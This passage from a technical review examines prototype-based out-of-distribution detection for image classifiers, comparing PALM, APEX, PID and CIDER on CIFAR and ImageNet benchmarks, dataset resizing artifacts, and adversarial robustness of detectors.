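The degree of collapse does not predict the error rate here. The one-layer version was slightly more collapsed than the default, yet its FPR95 was 22 points higher. With a small vision transformer, another type of image network, the full method lowered FPR95 from 90% to 83% even though the classes became less tight (NC₁ rose from 2.47 to 2.75). The frozen projector helps, but something other than tighter classes must account for part of the gain.

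Collapse may instead determine which score works best. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and found that those based on class means or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks. They also used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. When they moved from VGG-13 to ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist had 55% to 80% less excess error than the strongest single score used throughout. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, though, the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same length.

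PALM therefore has conflicting requirements. Its test score measures distance to a class mean, which suits collapsed classes, but its sub-class prototypes are useful only in classes that have not collapsed. The conflict may be less severe if sub-clusters could shape the embedding before the classes tighten. In Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's experiments, groups based on the images appeared early in training, and the labels' influence grew later.

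Two other papers argue that collapse harms detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) holds that collapse confines the embeddings to a few directions, which hides simple geometric structures in unfamiliar images. Yang, Kar and colleagues make a similar argument for networks trained on one kind of image. Harun and colleagues trained on 100 varied classes. Separating these requires many different features, some of which also distinguish unfamiliar images, whereas a network trained only on tissue slides needs far fewer features.

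### How a new class lands on a known one

All distance scores assume that unfamiliar inputs lie away from the known classes. Gul and colleagues make the strongest version of this assumption, that such inputs remain "uniformly distant" from the class prototypes, but training a classifier does not encourage this arrangement.

A network that distinguishes types of tissue, for example, may be trained only on microscope slides, so features that distinguish slides from other pictures never help it choose a label. The classification loss doesn't preserve these features, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to shrink them. The network can then give a photograph of a carpet with the right texture features that match one of the tissue types.

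Yang, Kar and colleagues express this by splitting the squared distance between two embeddings into two parts:

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \lVert P(z - z') \rVert^2 + \lVert P_{\perp}(z - z') \rVert^2$$

$P$ keeps the directions that distinguish the classes, and $P_{\perp}$ keeps the rest. The $P_{\perp}$ part of the squared distance between $z$ and $z'$ is at most $2\lVert P_{\perp} z \rVert^2 + 2\lVert P_{\perp} z' \rVert^2$. If training has shrunk the components in those remaining directions for both familiar and unfamiliar images, this part is tiny, and the distance depends almost entirely on the directions that distinguish the classes.

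The Mahalanobis score should be able to amplify these small differences. Suppose one tissue type has a variance of 0.04 along a class direction and 0.0001 along a suppressed one. The carpet matches the class mean in the first direction but is 0.05 away in the second. Its squared distance from the mean is 0.0025, far below the typical 0.04 for real tissue, so straight-line distance fails to detect it. The Mahalanobis score divides the squared difference in each direction by the variance in that direction, so the carpet scores 25, compared with about 2 for real tissue.

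Researchers often add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the carpet's value falls to 0.25 and the value for real tissue falls to about 0.8, so the carpet again looks more familiar. The embedding still contains the information that separates them, but the score no longer reflects it. In 38 of 40 training splits across the eight collections, unfamiliar images had more energy in the suppressed directions than familiar ones.

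Yang, Kar and colleagues use DINOv2 as a teacher to restore the missing features. They strip DINOv2's embeddings of the directions that distinguish the known classes, then train the new network to predict what remains alongside its usual labels. This lowered ResNet-50's average FPR95 on images from other domains by 12 points with the Mahalanobis score and 13 points with kNN. As in APEX, DINOv2 adds outside knowledge.

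Training on varied classes reduces the problem but does not remove it, since Li and colleagues found overlap even in networks trained on ImageNet. A network can also rely too much on features that known and unknown classes share. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, call this a familiarity trap. If the network responds to background or texture, a new class with the same background lands near the known ones. SpHOR trains the class vectors to be at right angles to each other, which should encourage separate features for each class. It also blends pairs of training images. An equal blend of a lamp and a clock has half of each label, so the loss favours an embedding between the two classes over one close to either prototype. In tests on closely related birds, aircraft and cars, SpHOR improved AUROC by up to 5.2% over earlier methods. It trains with one prototype per class, so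 the gain does not depend on sub-clusters.

### Coarse and fine labels

Labels determine which differences a network has to preserve. If bicycles and motorcycles share the label "vehicle", a network can ignore the differences between them, and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's superclass experiment suggests that it often does. A network that ignores them has probably lost much of what would distinguish either one from an unfamiliar moped. Separate labels would force it to keep those features. Sub-class prototypes, which are meant to recover such detail from coarse labels, can't restore features that the network has already discarded.

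Detection under coarse and fine labels is hard to compare because the labels also determine which inputs count as unfamiliar. A moped is a new class for a network trained on "bicycle" and "motorcycle", but it belongs to a known class if the label is "vehicle". A fair comparison would use inputs outside both sets of labels, such as house numbers. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier trained networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on its 20 superclasses, but their main analysis ranks the detection scores within each label set. This ranking shows which score to choose for each label set, but not whether finer labels improve detection.

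When Lu and colleagues removed labels from PALM altogether, its FPR95 was 15 points higher than with 100 labels. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested detection with features from DINOv2, which learned them without labels. It wrongly accepted only 1% of images from other domains, but 81% of images from classes left out of the same domain. Detection could tell other kinds of pictures from tissue slides, but it usually missed new types of tissue. Both results suggest that labels help, but they don't show how fine the labels should be.

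### Unseen subtypes of a known class

A classifier trained on terriers and poodles under the label "dog" will eventually receive a greyhound. The label includes greyhounds, so a detector would be wrong to reject the image, even though it differs from everything in the training data. Tight sub-class prototypes make this mistake more likely. If the greyhound's features lie between those of the known breeds, a class-level prototype may accept the image while the sub-class prototypes reject it, as they did with the adjustable lamp.

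Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested scores on unseen subtypes. One test used BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader categories and puts different classes from each category in the training and test sets. In another, they trained on CIFAR-100's superclasses and left one class out of each.

They argue that a detector should reject an input if the classifier's label for it is wrong. For example, it should accept a greyhound labelled "dog" but reject one labelled "cat". Their measure, AURC, is the average error rate as predictions are added one at a time, from most to least confident, so lower is better. If only the third of four predictions is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If only the last is wrong, the average is 0.063.

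The next table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a vision transformer, with the largest softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance as scores.

| Known data | Test inputs | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | Known subtypes | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| BREEDS | Unseen subtypes | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | Unseen classes in known superclasses | 70 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 219 |
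| CIFAR-100 | New classes (TinyImageNet) | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis score was better than softmax on two of the three tests with new classes but clearly worse on both tests with unseen subtypes. Distance from the training examples is a poor guide to errors when many unusual inputs still get the correct label. This explains only part of the gap, since softmax was also better on known subtypes.

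The comparison is also limited because the transformer had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the BREEDS images, so the unseen subtypes were not completely new to it. The result for known subtypes also depends on numerical precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, many softmax probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic. Without it, the softmax value rises from 1.9 to 4.6, almost the same as for Mahalanobis.

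The Mahalanobis score here uses one mean per class. Jaeger and colleagues did not test sub-class prototypes. These could make the problem worse by shrinking the accepted region, or they could help if a new subtype lies close to one known subtype but far from the class mean, as a new kind of floor lamp might. Researchers could settle this by training PALM on the broad categories in BREEDS and counting how often the detector rejects correctly labelled members of unseen subtypes.

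Whether rejection is a mistake also depends on the application. A photo album should file a greyhound under "dog", but a doctor may want to know that a tumour is an unfamiliar type even if the diagnosis is broadly right. A detector with both levels of prototype could keep the label and add a warning when the input is close to the class-level prototype but far from every sub-class prototype. It would also label the microphone stand between the two kinds of lamp as a lamp, with the same warning.

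### What a sub-cluster stands for

The assignment step groups embeddings without requiring the groups to be kinds of object. It might divide lamps by shape, but also by viewing angle or by the surface they stand on. A prototype for lamps on wooden tables would be close to a vase on a wooden table and far from a lamp on grass. The detector would then accept the vase as in-distribution and flag the lamp as out-of-distribution, even though the clusters are tight and well separated.

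The clearest examples come from ProtoPNet, which learns prototypes for parts of birds. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* examined ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for each species. For the western grebe, five of the ten showed the neck, and for the red-breasted merganser, two showed only background. After the researchers rotated a photograph of a grebe by 25°, one of its closest prototypes was a patch of background from another species. In a user study, people found many of the prototypes unhelpful. Sub-class prototypes average whole images, so these errors may be less common, but those images also include background.

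Training can create clusters that have no basis in the images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. The embeddings first formed ten groups, matching the real classes, and later separated into 20. A loss that pushes the sub-clusters of a class apart could separate arbitrary groups in the same way. Clear gaps between sub-clusters after such training are therefore weak evidence that the class contained different kinds of images before training.

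PALM's losses do not push the sub-clusters of a class apart, so its groups are less likely to be artificial. Researchers could check the groups by training PALM on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, with five prototypes each, and comparing the sub-clusters with the 100 class labels withheld from training. If bicycles and motorcycles shared a prototype while buses had two, one for each common viewing angle, the sub-clusters would reflect appearance more than the type of vehicle.

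## What the benchmark results show

The papers on PALM, APEX and PID each claim the best result to date on CIFAR-100. All three use a ResNet-34 network and the same five sets of unfamiliar images, so one table can list their averages alongside those of earlier methods.

| Method | Where the figure appears | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Its own paper | 46.89% | 87.67% |
| CIDER | PALM paper | 40.85% | 89.34% |
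| CIDER | APEX and PID papers | 46.97% | 87.21% |
| DMPL | APEX and PID papers | 35.93% | 90.62% |
| NPOS | PALM, APEX and PID papers | 32.01% | 89.84% |
| PALM | Its own paper, main result | 28.02% | 93.82% |
| PALM | Its own paper, three runs | 31.34% | 93.02% |
| PALM | APEX and PID papers | 33.41% | 92.47% |
| APEX | Its own paper | 29.32% | 92.91% |
| PID | Its own paper | 25.27% | 93.93% |

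PALM's entries differ from each other by more than 5 points, which is more than the gap between APEX and PID. Whether a new method beats PALM can therefore depend on which PALM entry it is compared with.

### Why the figures for one method differ

In 2026, Peng and colleagues and *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* both listed PALM's average error rate as 33.41%, while *Halt the Hallucination*, which proposes a detector that rejects inputs in stages, listed 33.58%. These results are almost certainly not independent, since the PALM figures for each of the five collections agree to the second decimal place in all three papers. The 33.58% average differs only because it also includes MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

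A single repeat at 33.41% does not contradict the original result. PALM's standard deviation between runs is 3.88 points, so two single runs would differ by more than 4 points on average, and a gap of 5.4 points is not unusual.

Chance is less likely to explain the difference in CIDER's results. Its three-run average is 46.45%, with a standard deviation of 2.01 points, and the 40.85% in the PALM paper is almost three standard deviations lower. The error rate on iSUN fell from 72% in the CIDER paper to 46% in the PALM paper, while the rate on LSUN rose from 16% to 30%. Some difference in training probably caused these changes. The figures in the APEX and PID papers are within 0.3 points of those in the CIDER paper on every collection.

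### Claims of a best result

APEX beats the repeated PALM run but not the published one. The loss to the published run is uncertain, because APEX's printed average is 29.32%, but its figures for the five collections average 27.70%, which would put it 0.3 points ahead. Comparing averages over several runs is fairer. APEX leads PALM's three-run average by 2 points, but if APEX's reported spread comes from three runs, that lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 2.4 points.

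The evidence is stronger for PID. Its lead over the same PALM average is about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.6 if the average is recalculated from PALM's figures for the individual collections.

The PID paper reports a 24% relative reduction in FPR95 over a repeated run of PALM, which it calls its "closest competitor". Against PALM's published result, the reduction is 10%, and the difference in AUROC is only 0.11 points. NPOS, at 32.01%, is also closer to PID on FPR95 than the repeated PALM run is. In the paper's table, NPOS has a lower FPR95 on Textures (25% against 31%) and PALM has a slightly higher AUROC on Places365, so PID does not lead on all five datasets and both measures, as the paper claims it does.

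The choice of out-of-distribution test datasets can reverse a ranking. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, *Halt the Hallucination* reports a better average FPR95 for PALM (13.1%) than for CIDER (14.0%). If MNIST is excluded from the same results, CIDER does better, averaging 13.0% to PALM's 15.1%.

### Better on house numbers, worse on CIFAR-10

The hardest unfamiliar images in these papers come from CIFAR-10, whose small photographs resemble those in CIFAR-100. FPR95 hardly separates the methods on these images, since it is between 84% and 90% for all of them; random scoring would give 95%. AUROC shows the differences more clearly. The next table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-100, using the figures in the PID paper.

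| Method | House numbers (far-OOD) | CIFAR-10 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 79.80 | 76.30 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, kNN score | 92.78 | 75.91 |
| SSD+ | 94.19 | 73.70 |
| CIDER | 95.17 | 73.30 |
| PALM | 99.23 | 70.21 |
| PID | 99.56 | 67.71 |

Each step down the table improves the detection of house numbers and worsens the detection of CIFAR-10 images. PALM's own paper reports a somewhat better 72.28% on CIFAR-10, still 4 points below plain softmax confidence. Prototypes may not be the cause of this pattern, since the energy score, which uses none, also has a lower AUROC than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 (70.50%) and a higher one on house numbers (85.25%). The methods also differ in many ways besides their prototypes. Still, these results do not support the idea that describing each class more finely helps a detector recognise unfamiliar objects of a similar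 kind.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* reports a similar gap for ProtoPNet on birds, with an AUROC of 95.8% for house numbers and 69.1% for unseen species. The test has no softmax baseline, so we can't tell whether relying on prototypes made the unseen species harder to detect. The network also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the unseen species may not have been entirely new to it.

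### One collection behind the near-OOD averages

PALM, APEX and PID nevertheless report better near-OOD averages than earlier methods. The averages cover CIFAR-10, LSUN-F, ImageNet-F and ImageNet-R. Most of the improvement comes from ImageNet-R, where the R stands for "resize". The table compares the averages, in percent, with and without ImageNet-R.

| Method | FPR95, all four | FPR95, without ImageNet-R | AUROC, all four | AUROC, without ImageNet-R |
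|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 87.2 | 87.5 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, kNN score | 78.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| CIDER | 77.9 | 84.9 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| PALM, own paper | 64.4 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| PALM, repeated | 66.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 75.4 |
| APEX | 63.3 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 76.8 |
| PID | 63.6 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

Without ImageNet-R, PID's advantage in FPR95 over the supervised contrastive network falls from 15 points to 3, and its AUROC goes from 1 point better to more than 2 points worse. The published version of PALM has the best AUROC, but by only 0.3 points. All the methods with several prototypes per class keep a modest advantage in FPR95.

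The ImageNet-R images in this test are ordinary photographs reduced in size. The PID paper attributes its result on them to robustness against extreme variations in style and texture, but that explanation would suit a different collection with the same short name, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects.

### What resizing does to an image

The resized and cropped versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN.

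Shrinking a picture can leave traces unrelated to its content. Suppose the brightness in a photograph of grass alternates between 200 and 100 from blade to blade. A program that keeps one pixel out of every eight may put a 200 next to a 100, creating jagged jumps called aliasing. A program that averages each block of eight pixels instead produces values near 150 throughout. Aliasing is rare in CIFAR images, so a detector can recognise pictures shrunk the first way by their noise.

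*CSI* (2020) found artificial noise of this kind in the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets. Total variation, a simple score that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, detected images from these sets surprisingly well without using class information. The paper therefore introduced cleaner versions made with a corrected resizing operation, LSUN-F and ImageNet-F, which are used in the near-OOD test.

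Comparing the two ImageNet sets gives an idea of how much the noise matters. PID wrongly accepts 69% of the clean images and 19% of the resized ones, and the repeated PALM run accepts 68% and 29%. The artifacts do not help every detector, since the softmax baseline accepts 86% of both sets and SSD+ accepts more of the resized images (84%) than the clean ones (77%). The two sets also contain different selections of ImageNet classes, which may account for part of the difference.

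Other researchers found the same weakness when they changed the resizing method. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested CIFAR-trained detectors on LSUN images shrunk in several ways. Existing detectors had unusually low error rates with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels and produces images most like the standard resized set. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports severe aliasing with linear interpolation too, and switched to a more elaborate method to make its test harder.

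Cropping avoids aliasing, but *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that every image in the widely shared cropped versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet has a black frame two pixels wide. Removing the frame changed the results of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector more than those of the paper's own method.

### The usual test without LSUN and iSUN

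These faults also affect the main CIFAR-100 comparison, which includes LSUN. The repeated PALM run wrongly accepts 11% of the images in the usual LSUN set but 79% of those in the clean LSUN-F. The rates for CIDER are 16% and 91%. If the usual set is the cropped one, part of the difference comes from the cropping rather than the faults, because a small patch of a room looks less like a CIFAR image than the whole room does.

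The evidence about iSUN is less direct because none of these papers measured the noise in it. Its images come from the same download as the faulty LSUN and TinyImageNet sets, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) confirms that researchers typically shrink them to 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking alone does not make a collection easy, because Places365 goes through the same step and remains the hardest of the five.

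The next table shows FPR95 in percent and leaves out both collections. All averages are calculated from the figures for the individual collections, so APEX's five-set average differs from the printed one.

| Method | All five collections | SVHN, Places365 and Textures |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER, APEX and PID papers | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| CIDER, PALM paper | 40.8 | 42.7 |
| DMPL | 35.9 | 41.9 |
| PALM, repeated | 33.4 | 38.3 |
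| NPOS | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| PALM, own paper | 28.0 | 33.8 |
| APEX | 27.7 | 33.5 |
| PID | 25.3 | 33.0 |

On the three remaining collections, NPOS, PALM as originally published, APEX and PID are within 1.5 points of one another. Adapting the number of prototypes to each class gains at most 0.8 points there over PALM's original result. PALM's advantage over CIDER is much more consistent across papers, at 9 points in the PALM paper and 11 points in the later ones.

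### Larger images

The ImageNet-100 benchmark compares the same methods on larger images. Its out-of-distribution data are two collections of scenes (SUN and Places), Textures, and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Peng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 37.47% for CIDER, 33.89% for PALM and 32.43% for APEX. These differences are smaller than on CIFAR-100, with APEX improving on CIDER by 5 points instead of almost 18. One likely reason is that the prototypes can shape only the last part of the pre-trained network.

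APEX has the lowest average in that comparison, but the table omits the prototype-free SSD+, whose average Lu and colleagues measured at 32.35%. Neither method is clearly better. SSD+ does better on both scene collections, accepting 30% of SUN images where APEX accepts 42%. APEX does better on Textures (17% against 26%) and iNaturalist (31% against 38%), and has a higher average AUROC (94.3% against 92.6%).

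### Comparisons by other researchers

A shared benchmark removes some of these problems because every method is tested on the same images with the same code. Lu and colleagues tested PALM on OpenOOD. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest AUROC of the 11 methods for both near-OOD inputs (93.0%) and far-OOD inputs (98.1%). On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, it ranked seventh, below the softmax baseline, although Lu and colleagues describe its performance as superior on both datasets.

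In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) retrained CIDER and other methods three times each with the OpenOOD code. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, CIDER had an AUROC of 78.4% with the softmax score, 10 points below an ordinary classifier. CIDER was designed for distance scores, and Lu and colleagues list it at 90.7% on the same test, so the low result mainly reflects a mismatch between the score and the training. The mismatch was much worse for PFS, a method that trains with real unfamiliar images, which reached 93.8% with softmax and 14.4% with kNN.

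*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) offers a more neutral comparison because it does not promote a new detector. It compares ordinary cross-entropy training with three alternatives, one of which learns one prototype per class and pulls examples toward it. The study trained every version five times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and chose the training settings by classification accuracy on familiar images. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

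This result counts against the assumption that training with prototypes by itself improves detection. It is weaker evidence about CIDER or PALM, because Genç and colleagues turned the distances to the prototypes into softmax probabilities and scored inputs with those probabilities rather than the distances.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores instead of training losses. With VGG-13 networks, confidence scores such as energy were among the best on near-OOD inputs, while scores based on geometry did better on more distant ones. The near-OOD result agrees with PALM's poor performance on CIFAR-10 images. Class-typical matching, a geometric score that compares an input with a prototype of each class, did especially well with the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. It contributed less with a fine-tuned vision transformer, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed how the classes were arranged.

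Larger studies have so far focused on scores computed from already trained networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) evaluates 21 detectors, including the Mahalanobis and kNN scores, on OpenOOD across differently trained models. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses 38 pretrained networks on five benchmarks, with Mahalanobis++ as its main baseline. Neither includes CIDER or PALM in its comparison. It therefore remains open whether sub-class prototypes improve detection with a large pretrained network, whose embedding may already separate the kinds of object within a class.

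### Deliberately altered images

All the results so far concern images that nobody altered to fool the detector. An attacker who knows the network can calculate how each pixel affects the familiarity score $s$ and change all the pixels slightly in the most useful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \eta\, \text{sign}\, \nabla_x s(x_t)\big)$$

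Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. If the similarity to the nearest prototype has a slope of 0.005 with respect to each value, shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises it by about 0.15. A person would hardly notice the change, but it would lift the bicycle's similarity from 0.55 to 0.70, above the threshold of 0.62. Reversing the sign of the step lowers the similarity, which makes a familiar image look unfamiliar.

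Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked detectors that separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 and from house numbers, in both directions. Small changes to the images easily defeated the softmax and Mahalanobis scores. Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole, was somewhat harder to defeat, as were combinations of several networks. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested newer scores. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, PGD reduced the AUROC of SCALE, ASH, GEN and NNGuide to below 1%, so each detector ranked almost every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in the wrong order. NNGuide's use of distances to training examples did not protect it.

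Training can provide some protection, though early attempts mostly failed. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) attacked detectors designed to withstand altered images, using larger alterations than their developers had used. Almost all the detectors did worse than chance. In the same paper, training on altered versions of both familiar images and real unfamiliar ones gave better results.

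*RODEO* (2025) shows that a detector built for robustness can still perform worse under attack. In a test where one CIFAR-10 class is familiar and the other nine are not, the detector's average AUROC fell from 87.4% on unaltered images to 70.2% under a strong PGD attack. AUROC under attack ranged from 55% for cats to 81% for automobiles.

None of these studies tests CIDER, PALM, PID or APEX. The last three normally use the Mahalanobis distance and train without altered images, so there is little reason to expect them to withstand attacks that defeated the same score elsewhere. Tighter clusters might force an attacker to make larger changes, but a network that produces tighter clusters may also react more strongly to each pixel change. Attacking PALM and CIDER with the same score and the same limit on pixel changes would show which effect is larger.
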